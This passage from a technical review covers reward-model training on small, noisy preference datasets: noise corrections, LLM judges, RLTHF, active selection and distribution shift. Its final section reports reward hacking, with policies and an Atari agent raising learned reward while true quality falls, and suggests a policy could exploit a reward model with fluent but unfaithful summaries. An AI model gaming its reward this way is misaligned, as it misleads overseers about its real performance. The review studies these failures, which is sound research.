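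$$L_{\text{unbiased}}(t)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-t})-\varepsilon\log(1+e^{t})}{1-2\varepsilon}=\log(1+e^{-t})-\frac{\varepsilon t}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check the correction, consider a comparison whose true margin is *t*. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of *L*(*t*), and reversed with probability ε, which gives a loss of *L*(−*t*). The extra terms in *t* cancel in the weighted average, leaving log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>).

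Two variants of DPO correct for noisy labels. Mitchell's cDPO (2023) uses label smoothing, and rDPO, by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), uses the unbiased correction that Natarajan and colleagues set out for classifiers in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, list both among the methods for making preference training robust.

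### What happens when the model can fit every label

If 90% of careful labels would favour response A and 20% of labels then flip at random, about 74% of the recorded labels will favour A. The table shows the probability that minimises each loss, first with unlimited labels on this comparison and then with a single label that the model can fit without affecting any other.

| Loss | Unlimited labels | One label |
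|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74% | Approaches 100% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 64% | 80% |
| Unbiased correction, ε = 0.2 | 90% | No minimum |

With unlimited labels, only the unbiased correction recovers the true preference. Label smoothing moves the estimate further from the truth, although A still scores higher. With one label, smoothing does better than the unbiased correction. If a share *q* of the recorded labels favours A, the unbiased loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This is 90% for *q* = 0.74, but if the only label favours A, *q* is 1 and the formula gives 133%, which no margin can produce.

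The unbiased loss has no lower bound. With ε at 0.2, it is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −0.95 at a margin of 3, and −10 at a margin of 30. When a model can fit every label, the uncorrected loss also keeps falling, but its slope shrinks to 0.00005 in magnitude at a margin of 10, while the unbiased loss's slope always stays above a third. Since a probe can fit all 500 labels, training on the unbiased loss keeps widening the margins, including those on the flipped labels.

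A wrong guess at the flip rate ε makes this worse. The term that drives the margins apart has a coefficient of ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.48 when ε is 24.5% and 1.42 when it is 37%. Both rates are compatible with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

A penalty on the squared weights restores a finite minimum, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the loss falls. Early stopping also limits the margins, but both measures shrink the differences between the three losses. When a linear probe starts from zero, the first update has the same direction under all three losses and gives the same rankings as the simplest prototype method. A very strong penalty has the same result.

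If a smoothed probe instead trains until it fits every label, every training margin ends up at log((1 − ε)/ε), whether the label is right or wrong. Changing ε then multiplies all the weights by the same number, which changes the model's confidence but not its rankings. Tuning ε can therefore improve accuracy only between these extremes. Label smoothing is the safer of the two corrections for 500 labels, but it will probably make scores less extreme rather than more accurate.

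Another correction keeps the large-sample guarantee and has a lower bound. Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues described in 2017, applies the flips to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label:

$$L_{\text{forward}}(t)=-\log\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(t)\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss can't fall below 0.22. A label that contradicts the model by a margin of 5 produces only 2% of the gradient it would under the uncorrected loss. This limits the harm from wrong labels when the model is already accurate, but it also weakens correct labels that might fix an inaccurate model.

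### What the experiments tested

Few experiments on noisy preferences use sets of only a few hundred labels. Im and Li tested sets as small as 200 simulated examples, and the smallest set in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) had 1,000 comparisons. Most other tests use much larger sets.

| Experiment | Training set | Noise in the training labels | Test labels |
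|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, simulated features | 200 to 2,000 examples | Added flips, up to 50% | Clean |
| Im and Li, statements about AI behaviour | About 900 per behaviour | Added flips, up to 50% | Unflipped |
| Duan and colleagues, small sets | 1,000 to 20,000 comparisons | Natural | Natural labels and benchmarks |
| Duan and colleagues, noise test | 40,000 comparisons | Added flips, 10 to 40% | Natural labels and benchmarks |
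| Duan and colleagues, label smoothing | 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons | Natural | Natural labels and benchmarks |
| Pan and colleagues | Taken from datasets of 28,264 to 118,251 ratings | Added flips, 5 to 20% | Unflipped |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 8,677 comparisons, and the larger HelpSteer3 | Natural | Benchmarks |

Duan and colleagues compared label smoothing with the uncorrected loss on two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters, using two sizes of training set. Smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 points on held-out comparisons and by between −3.4 and +2.4 points on RewardBench. Accuracy on Anthropic's test of helpful, honest and harmless answers fell every time, by 1.0 to 2.7 points, but 2.7 points is only six of that test's 221 comparisons. Overall, smoothing had no consistent effect on accuracy, which fits the argument above.

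Im and Li tested uncorrected losses on simulated data. They generated two clusters of examples with 512 features each, flipped some of the labels, and trained a linear model for ten passes. They repeated each test 100 times and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean examples. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then roughly in a straight line towards 50% as the flip rate approached 50%. It stayed high up to a higher flip rate when there were more examples or the clusters were tighter. According to their theory, the number of examples needed at a flip rate of ε grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for random flips in general.

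The same pattern held for Llama models trained on statements that an AI with a certain trait would or wouldn't agree with. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for one trait and 5.1 for another, and the model tolerated more flipped labels for the first trait. The instruction-tuned version separated the statements more widely and was more robust to flipped labels. A smaller model did worse on both measures. Judging these statements is easier than choosing between two plausible answers, so models may not tolerate the same flip rates on ordinary preference data.

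The logistic loss used in DPO, a squared loss and a hinge loss gave similar results. Unlike the logistic loss, the squared loss has a finite target margin, as label smoothing does. When training stops after a few passes, the quality of the features seems to matter more than the choice of loss. Im and Li recommend checking how well the features separate preferred from rejected responses before deciding whether to use a noise-robust method.

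### Noise that varies from one example to the next

People make more mistakes on confusing prompts than on clear ones, so a single ε is too low for some examples and too high for others. Pan and colleagues designed a method called SelectiveRM for this case. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections of items. It works on ratings of single responses, which the researchers reduced to high or low. Each training step goes as follows:

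1. A frozen reward model turns each prompt and response into features *z*<sub>i</sub>.
2. A small network reads the features and predicts a rating *r̂*<sub>i</sub>.
3. The algorithm calculates a cost for matching each label *r*<sub>i</sub> with each prediction *r̂*<sub>j</sub>. The cost is low if the two responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label:

$$C_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

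4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the total weight, and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The network trains on the matched pairs.

The researchers set κ, the fraction of labels kept, to 1 minus the noise rate estimated by Cleanlab. Suppose eight of ten similar responses have high labels and two have low ones. The network learns to predict high ratings for all ten, so the two low labels have the highest loss, and a κ of 0.8 excludes them.

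The next table shows the share of variation in the unflipped test labels that the predictions explain (*R*²) when 20% of the training labels are flipped. ILDE was the strongest competing method on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Forward correction | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
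| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

Forward correction helped a little, and SelectiveRM helped much more. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from discarding labels. On HelpSteer, a version that ignored the similarity between responses still reached 0.279. But the experiments don't test the method's main purpose, because Pan and colleagues set flip rates by whether a label was high or low, not for each example.

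SelectiveRM would probably lose much of its advantage on 500 comparisons. Matching a label to the prediction for its own response adds no distance, so if the 500 prompts are unrelated, that will usually be the best match. SelectiveRM then in effect drops the labels that fit the model's predictions worst. This works only until the model memorises the labels, after which even the wrong ones fit well. SelectiveRM also depends on a good estimate of κ. If Cleanlab overestimates the noise, as it may have done for HH-RLHF, SelectiveRM will discard many correct labels.

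### A Bayesian model with few active features

Duan and colleagues try to make the reward model harder to mislead in the first place. Their model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors θ<sub>k</sub> and multiplies them by shared non-negative weights Φ<sub>k</sub>:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

The model treats both the factors and the weights as uncertain. For each response, the network produces a probability distribution over the factors, and training averages the Bradley-Terry loss over random samples from it. A second term penalises distributions that differ from a prior favouring small values, so a factor gets a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This resembles the L1 penalty on a probe, except that the network also learns the factors.

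The most relevant experiment for small sets trained Bayesian and plain versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 to 20,000 comparisons with natural noise. The Bayesian version beat the plain one at every size, and its lead grew as the training set shrank. When trained on 1,000 comparisons, it matched the RewardBench score of the plain version trained on 20,000.

The apparent twentyfold reduction in labels is relative to a weak baseline. Even with 40,000 comparisons, the plain model scored only 64.5% on RewardBench. The small-set test also compares the Bayesian model only with plain Bradley-Terry training, not with a probe or any other form of regularisation. If both models trained for two passes, as in the main experiments, the plain one may have had too few updates with 1,000 comparisons. A fair test would tune each method separately at 1,000 labels and repeat the comparison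 on many random samples.

In the noise test, Duan and colleagues flipped up to 40% of 40,000 labels. At the highest rate, the Bayesian model improved on the plain one by up to 16.7% and did about as well as the plain model did with 10 to 20% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, the 40,000 labels carry at most as much information as 1,600 unflipped ones, so the result is more relevant to small sets than it looks. But the labels are still much harder to memorise than 1,600 would be, because they cover 40,000 different prompts.

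The Bayesian model may also help with consistent mistakes, which corrections for random flips don't address. On the RM-Bench examples where the worse response is longer and more heavily formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the plain model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Both had trained on 40,000 comparisons with natural noise.

### How much do graded labels add?

A binary label is the same for a narrow win and a clear one. Graded labels such as "slightly better" keep the difference. In the ordinal method of Afsharrad and colleagues, the score gap *s* plus random noise falls somewhere on a line, and cut-offs ζ<sub>k</sub> divide the line into levels:

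$$P(\text{level } k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-s)-\sigma(\zeta_{k-1}-s)$$

With cut-offs at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and a gap of 1 in favour of the first response, the formula gives "significantly better" a probability of 12%, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24% and a tie 20%. The remaining 18% is spread over the labels that favour the other response. Training fits the cut-offs along with the scores, and a symmetric scale has only three to fit.

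If labellers do behave this way, then with these cut-offs a graded label on a near tie contains about 1.3 times as much information about the score gap as a binary label. If the gap is 2, meaning that 88% of binary labels would favour the same response, a graded label contains about three times as much. So 500 graded labels could be as informative as roughly 650 to 1,500 binary ones, if labellers use the scale consistently.

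Afsharrad and colleagues report one direct comparison of ordinal and binary training, using Llama 3.1 8B and the 8,677 training examples of HelpSteer2. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the binary model. That is a large improvement, but the figure of 282 is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, where the section scores for the same model and method imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors. The two results may come from different checkpoints.

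The average margin of the errors also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, and the researchers conclude that the ordinal model is less confident when it is wrong. However, the ordinal method penalises large cut-offs, which keeps all its scores small, while the binary loss lets scores keep growing. Dividing each error's margin by the model's typical margin would show how much of the drop remains after accounting for this difference in scale.

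The paper's main tests compare the ordinal loss with simpler ways of using the grades. One method, soft labels, applies label smoothing with a different ε for each level, such as 5% for the strongest preference and 35% for the weakest. Another multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. Averaged over three base models and two datasets, the ordinal loss scored 78.5% on RewardBench, the multiplied loss 76.8% and soft labels 73.8%. The ordinal loss came first in three of the six tests. Its lead over the multiplied loss is no larger than the variation between similar runs in the paper's noise experiments, so a developer who already has graded labels could reasonably start with the multiplied loss, which is simpler.

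### When filtering removes a minority's preferences

Methods that discard suspicious labels assume that correct labels agree with those on similar examples. A minority's preferences can violate this assumption even when every label is correct. Alipour and colleagues (2026), cited by Afsharrad and colleagues, found that even experienced Reddit moderators often disagree about the same content. The labels alone don't give a filter enough information to identify which of these disagreements are mistakes.

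Suppose labellers compare a gentle answer with a blunt one 100 times, and 20 of the labels come from people who sincerely prefer the blunt one. If the filter drops those 20 labels, an 80% preference for gentle answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, becomes a unanimous preference, which no finite gap can match. A reward model trained on the remaining labels loses the minority's view and becomes overconfident that people prefer gentle answers.

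Accuracy may even rise after filtering if the developer filters the test set in the same way, because the training and test sets then both lack the minority's choices. Testing on unfiltered labels avoids this, and reporting accuracy for each labeller shows whose choices the model predicts less accurately. When several people have labelled a pair, the developer can turn a split vote into a soft label instead of deleting it. A three-to-two split can become a soft label of 60%, which has a target margin of 0.41.

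A small set also makes it practical to check who produced the flagged labels. If a filter flags 20% of all labels and the errors are random slips, someone who labelled 50 comparisons should have about 10 flagged, give or take 3. Someone with 25 flagged has probably misunderstood the instructions or has different preferences from the other labellers, and the developer can ask them which.

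## Which comparisons should people label, and which can be left to an AI?

A developer who can pay for only 600 labels also has to decide which comparisons to use them on. Some comparisons may not need a person, because a capable language model can read the labelling instructions and pick the better response. This kind of prompted judge needs no human training labels, so it is the baseline that a reward model fine-tuned on a small human set has to beat.

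### How well do prompted judges match people?

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, which found that strong LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. The table adds results from *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), which used GPT-5 nano to judge answers from two advice forums, and from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which recruited 288 people online to compare arguments.

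| Task | Judge agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about engineering | 62–78% | 69.3% |
| Answers about cooking | 62–80% | 77.2% |
| Quality of arguments | 72.0%, with the majority vote | 56.0% |

The forum figures come from 60 items each, so sampling error alone is about 12 points either way. The two figures for arguments aren't directly comparable, since a majority vote is less noisy than one person's choice. A fairer test in *STATe-of-Thoughts* left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the judge matched the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the excluded person 84.1% of the time.

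AI judges do worse when the preference is unusual. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight prompted judges scored 47.9 and 50.4 on its two prediction targets, while an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences scored 50.5 and 55.8. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all misjudge people's preferences in the same way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 AI judges on questions in Indian languages, warns against treating agreement among models as agreement with people.

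A good use of the first 200 human labels is to test the AI judge on a random sample of comparisons. That sample is large enough to estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, how often the judge agrees with people. If the judge does well, people can concentrate on labeling the comparisons it is likely to get wrong.

### Correcting only the AI's likely mistakes

*RLTHF*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a way to find those comparisons:

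1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, using a short description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each comparison, the researchers subtract the score of the response that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
3. They sort the comparisons by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, and a small or negative gap means that it doesn't.
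4. Where the gap is strongly negative, the algorithm reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the comparisons next to that cut-off.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the larger gaps. The researchers then sort the comparisons again and people label another batch.

The researchers ran this loop on a random quarter of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate and the reward model 89.6%. On summaries, the figures were 78.8% and 88.0%. People had labelled 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset and 7% of the full summary dataset, and the researchers conclude that this matched full human labelling.

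These percentages amount to about 9,700 and 6,500 labels. Since the loop used only a quarter of the data, people labelled roughly a quarter of the comparisons it worked with. The experiments don't show how the method would perform with 600 labels.

The researchers also used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on the results with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of the model they started from, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset:

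| Training labels | HH-RLHF win rate | Summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

It is safer to treat RLTHF and full human labelling as equal. RLTHF's win rate was about 2 points higher on each dataset, but each win rate has a sampling margin of about 1.5 points, and an AI did the judging.

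Human labels on randomly chosen comparisons did little because most of them matched GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o labels three-quarters of comparisons correctly, relabelling a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the dataset.

But targeting human labels at the AI's errors wasn't enough on its own. In tests that started from the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the researchers kept the targeted human labels but stopped repeating them and stopped filtering the AI labels. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% with no human labels at all. The pattern on summaries was similar. The description of the random baseline doesn't include either step, so part of RLTHF's lead over it may come from them. A fairer control would repeat the random human labels four times too, and combine them with the same filtered AI labels.

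### What the 89.6% measures

The "human" answers in these experiments came from existing datasets, not new labelling. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries). They treated the altered labels as the truth throughout, including in the "all human" row of the table.

The researchers altered the labels because they believed the datasets contain many mistakes, and DPO on the altered labels did give a higher win rate, by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on summaries. But the change also removes the choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict. If a model's errors were unrelated to which labels had changed, 89.6% accuracy on the altered labels would mean about 70% on the original HH-RLHF labels, which is much closer to the usual results on this dataset.

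Real annotators would also make the loop less efficient. RLTHF sends people the comparisons that were hard for the AI, which may well be hard for people too. If labellers are right 75.5% of the time, as estimated earlier for Anthropic's crowdworkers, about a quarter of their answers would be wrong, and RLTHF counts each answer four times in training. Labels with this accuracy improve on GPT-4o's only where GPT-4o is right less than 75.5% of the time.

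### When the AI's errors follow a pattern

Like the confidence filter in GRAM-R²'s self-training, RLTHF can miss a consistent bias. If the AI nearly always picks the longer answer but the target users like short ones, the wrong labels get large positive gaps and go into the next training set without human review. The few labels that correctly favour a short answer get strongly negative gaps, and the algorithm reverses them, also without human review.

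As a safeguard, before the loop begins, the user reviews a sample of the labels that the reward model is most confident about. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 40 comparisons for a quarter of HH-RLHF. This check would expose an AI that had misunderstood the task, but a bias that spoiled 5% of the trusted labels would cause only about two errors in 40, which looks like ordinary noise. The 200 random labels used to test the judge are a better safeguard because they cover the whole dataset, and the developer can also break them down by length or topic.

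Choosing comparisons can itself create a bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, define the judge's error δ(*z*) on a comparison *z* as its probability of choosing the first response minus the human one. When a developer trains on the judge's labels, what matters is the average

$$b=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(z)\,v(z)\right]$$

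where *v*(*z*) is the difference between the two responses' features. Imagine a judge that overstates people's preference for longer answers by 10 points on coding questions and understates it by 10 points on essays. In an even mixture the errors cancel, and the judge looks unbiased about length. If the developer's selection method then picks 80% coding questions, the judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average.

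Du and colleagues estimate the human reward and the AI judge's bias together, and select comparisons that help separate the two. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, their method reduced a policy's measured shortfall from the best policy by 29.1%, compared with an otherwise matching design that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. It also predicted held-out human votes better. The method must learn the form of the bias from earlier comparisons labelled by both people and the judge, and the researchers prove that errors at that stage can reverse the advantage.

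### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Active selection means using the current reward model to decide which pairs people should label next. In a typical loop, the developer trains on a first batch, scores a pool of unlabelled pairs, has people label the most promising ones, and trains again. The main methods use different criteria for picking the most promising pairs.

The simplest rule based on uncertainty is to have people label the pairs for which the model's predicted preference is closest to 50%. This rule can't distinguish pairs that the model hasn't learned to rank from real ties, where another label would add little.

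One way to choose pairs for people to label is to find those on which several reward models, trained from different starting points or on different samples, disagree. If one model gives a response a 10% chance of winning and another gives it 90%, a label would show which model is closer. If both give it 50%, the average prediction is the same, but a label can't separate the models. A method called BALD measures disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

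**Expected information.** For a linear reward, statistics gives a formula for how much a set of comparisons reveals about the weights, called the Fisher information:

$$I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,v_iv_i^{\top}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the feature difference. A pair at 50% contributes 2.8 times as much as a pair at 90% with the same features, but doubling the feature difference quadruples the contribution. The best pairs therefore have large feature differences and predicted probabilities near 50%. D-optimal design chooses the set that maximises the determinant of *I*, which favours pairs that differ in varied ways. With 4,096 features and 600 labels, the determinant would be zero, so practitioners add a constant to the diagonal of *I*.

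Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied this formula to the last layer of reward models. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, and reported that two information-based designs were the most accurate and stable. The formula treats the features as fixed, but training may change them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers haven't fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks.

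### Does active selection beat random choice?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has the most relevant result for 600 labels. It used Anthropic's human labels in batches of 50 and averaged results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling did worse at first, when the model's predictions were poor, but caught up later. A rule that combined the two criteria did best. This suggests starting with varied comparisons, then moving to ones the model is uncertain about once its predictions are more reliable.

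Other experiments are less encouraging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and used several rules to choose two answers for an AI judge to label. The table shows how many points a reward model gained on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, after training on these labelled pairs. The researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

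| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain |
|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 22.4 |
| A strong answer and its toughest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 23.0 |
| One answer that may be the best and one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, and the two rules designed to find the best answer did worse, because they often compare two good answers. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in quality worked best, even though the formula gives little weight to pairs with an obvious winner. Such pairs also tend to differ more in their features and are easier to label correctly. Melikidze and colleagues report matching other methods with one-sixth of the data, but that result is for training policies. Reward models needed about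 40,000 comparisons to match the results of training on the full dataset.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained policies directly with DPO, generating new responses as training went on. They chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. For the policy they examined most closely, this gave no significant gain over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma 2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random pairs but not with selected ones. AI models supplied all the labels, and they tested only one selection method, on policies with at most 7 billion parameters.

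The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection significantly beat random selection when the estimate came from a set of separately trained networks, but failed when it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network. The paper's new method only equalled random selection.

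None of the tests on AI labels measured how much less reliable people's labels become when the questions are harder. Hejna and Sadigh's expert often couldn't tell the selected robot clips apart. If selecting harder pairs raises the flip rate from 24.5% to 35%, each label holds about a third as much information, which would cancel the whole advantage of a 50% pair over a 90% one.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review from a field with the same problem, recommends comparing any selection rule with several random runs, since published results for random selection on the same dataset differ by as much as 13%. It also recommends keeping a representative test set separate from the selected examples. A model tested only on pairs chosen for difficulty will look worse than it is, and the developer may tune it for the wrong mix of easy and hard pairs.

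### New pairs or repeated labels?

With 600 labels, a developer could label 600 pairs once or 200 pairs three times and take the majority vote. Assume that each label is right 75.5% of the time, that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and that new pairs cost nothing. By the formula for random flips, a single label is worth at most (2 × 0.755 − 1)² = 0.26 of a clean one. A majority of three is right with probability

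$$0.755^3+3\times0.755^2\times0.245=0.849$$

which makes it worth 0.49 of a clean label.

| Plan | Pairs | Accuracy of each final label | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 600 | 75.5% | 156 |
| Three labels each, majority vote | 200 | 84.9% | 98 |
| Three labels each, keeping the vote counts | 200 | – | 107 |

Labelling new pairs is clearly the best plan. Keeping the vote counts helps a little, because three votes to none is stronger evidence than two to one. The values in the last column are upper limits, since flipped labels do more harm when the preference is clear. If 90% of careful labels would favour the same response, the first two plans are equivalent to about 67 and 51 clean labels, so labelling new pairs is still better, but by less.

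The answer changes when pairs are scarce or expensive. If only 200 pairs exist, labelling each once gives as much information as 52 clean labels, and labelling each three times nearly doubles that. If preparing a pair costs more than about 1.3 times as much as labelling it once, three labels per pair give more information for the same money than one. Preparation could easily cost that much when a specialist has to write the responses, or when each response comes from a long robot trial.

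It also makes sense to collect repeated labels for part of a test set. A perfect reward model would score 75.5% against single labels and 84.9% against majority votes, so repeated labels measure accuracy better. But 600 single labels are still more sensitive than 200 majority votes for deciding which of two models is better. Having a second person label 100 of the pairs would also measure the agreement rate to within 9 or 10 points.

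Neither plan corrects a mistake that all the labellers share.

### Generating more training data from each label

Another way to get more training data from a small set is to have a model reason about each comparison many times. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) does this with a generative reward model built on Llama 3 8B. After initial training on written reasoning, the model judges each labelled comparison several times without seeing the label. *GFRIEND* sorts these verdicts into four grades, by whether they match the label and how confident their wording is, then pairs every matching verdict with every mismatching one. If two of five verdicts match, one human label yields six training pairs.

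Training uses a version of DPO that teaches the model to prefer the matching verdict in each pair. It gives each pair the weight

$$w=\log\left(1+e^{\alpha|g^+-g^-|}\right)$$

where the grades *g* can be 2 and 1 for confident and hesitant matches, and −2 and −1 for confident and hesitant mismatches. With α = 1, a pair of confident verdicts counts almost twice as much as a pair of hesitant ones.

The six pairs contain the model's reasoning but no new information about what people want. If the human label is wrong, all six pairs are wrong, and a confident verdict that was correct gets the heaviest penalty. Noisy labels could therefore do more harm here than in ordinary training.

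Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 comparisons from a public collection, and separately on 3,000 built from an online medical service. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, 3,000 comparisons | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
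| GFRIEND, 3,000 comparisons | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

GFRIEND greatly improved on the model it started from, but it only matched GPT-4o, which needed none of the 3,000 labels. The 2-point lead on the medical set is within the margin of error for 500 test comparisons. The method's practical benefit is that a developer can run a small judge privately, which may matter for medical data.

The controls are weak. The Bradley-Terry model scored below chance on two of the four sets, which suggests that it was poorly trained or that its training labels conflict with the test labels. In an ablation, replacing the weighted loss with ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 66.2%. Such a large drop is surprising when only the loss weighting changed, so the result needs replication.

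### Borrowing comparisons that resemble the target set

A developer can also reuse suitable labels that other people have made. In an early example, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024, *LRHP*) trained a model to represent each labelled comparison as a vector, so that comparisons expressing similar preferences would lie close together. They then searched a large collection for the comparisons closest to a target set of 2,000 about helpfulness and 2,000 about harmlessness. They trained a reward model on 80,000 of the matches, then on target data.

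| Comparisons used before the target data | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Closest by ordinary Llama 3 features | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Closest by LRHP's vectors | 75.1% | 75.8% |

These results are for Llama 3 8B, tested on Anthropic's comparisons. Random extra data hardly helped, so most of the gain came from choosing relevant comparisons. But the model that produced LRHP's vectors had trained on 849,000 comparisons, including 86,000 from Anthropic's dataset, the source of the target set. A developer with a new kind of preference wouldn't have that advantage, so the gains of 2.5 and 1.7 points with ordinary features are a more realistic guide. With Mistral 7B as the reward model, those gains were 0.6 and 2.0 points.

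## When does an adapted reward model carry over, and when does it fail?

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still score responses inaccurately in use. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same labellers, prompts and language models as the training set. In use, the prompts may be new and the users' preferences may differ from the labellers'. Accurate scoring is hardest when the responses come from a policy trained to raise the score, because training makes them differ from the labelled responses in whatever ways increase it.

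Anthropic's 2022 reward models predicted human preferences well on held-out comparisons but poorly on policies trained against them. The models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, so responses they gave a 73% chance of winning won about 73% of the time. Anthropic then had crowdworkers compare successive versions of the trained policies. The policies improved, but the crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the improvement that the reward models' scores predicted.

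*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives a starker example from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's reward from the model rose while its game score fell sharply.

### New prompts and new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the prompts come from a different source than the training prompts, from response shift, where the prompts are of the same kind but a different model writes the responses. Switching to a different language model always causes response shift, and so does training a policy.

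LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. To test a reward model trained partly on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

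| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses reduced the reward model's performance more than three times as much as changing the prompts. Some of that drop may come from the translation software, which can make a good summary harder to distinguish from a slightly worse one.

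New prompts may have little effect because the model scores a summary mostly on how it reads and makes little use of the original post. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A policy could exploit such a model by writing fluent summaries of things the post never mentioned.

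Calibration in this test was worst on lightly corrupted responses, because accuracy fell before confidence did. When corruption was heavy, confidence fell too. Small shifts are therefore the most likely to produce overconfident scores, and they are also the hardest to notice.

The researchers also tried to detect shifts from the scores alone, using −log(e<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>) for the two responses in a pair. In comparisons between an ordinary pair and one with translated responses, this measure identified the translated pair about 73% of the time. With translated prompts, it did so 63% of the time. It is a weak detector, perhaps because it depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training allows to vary from prompt to prompt.

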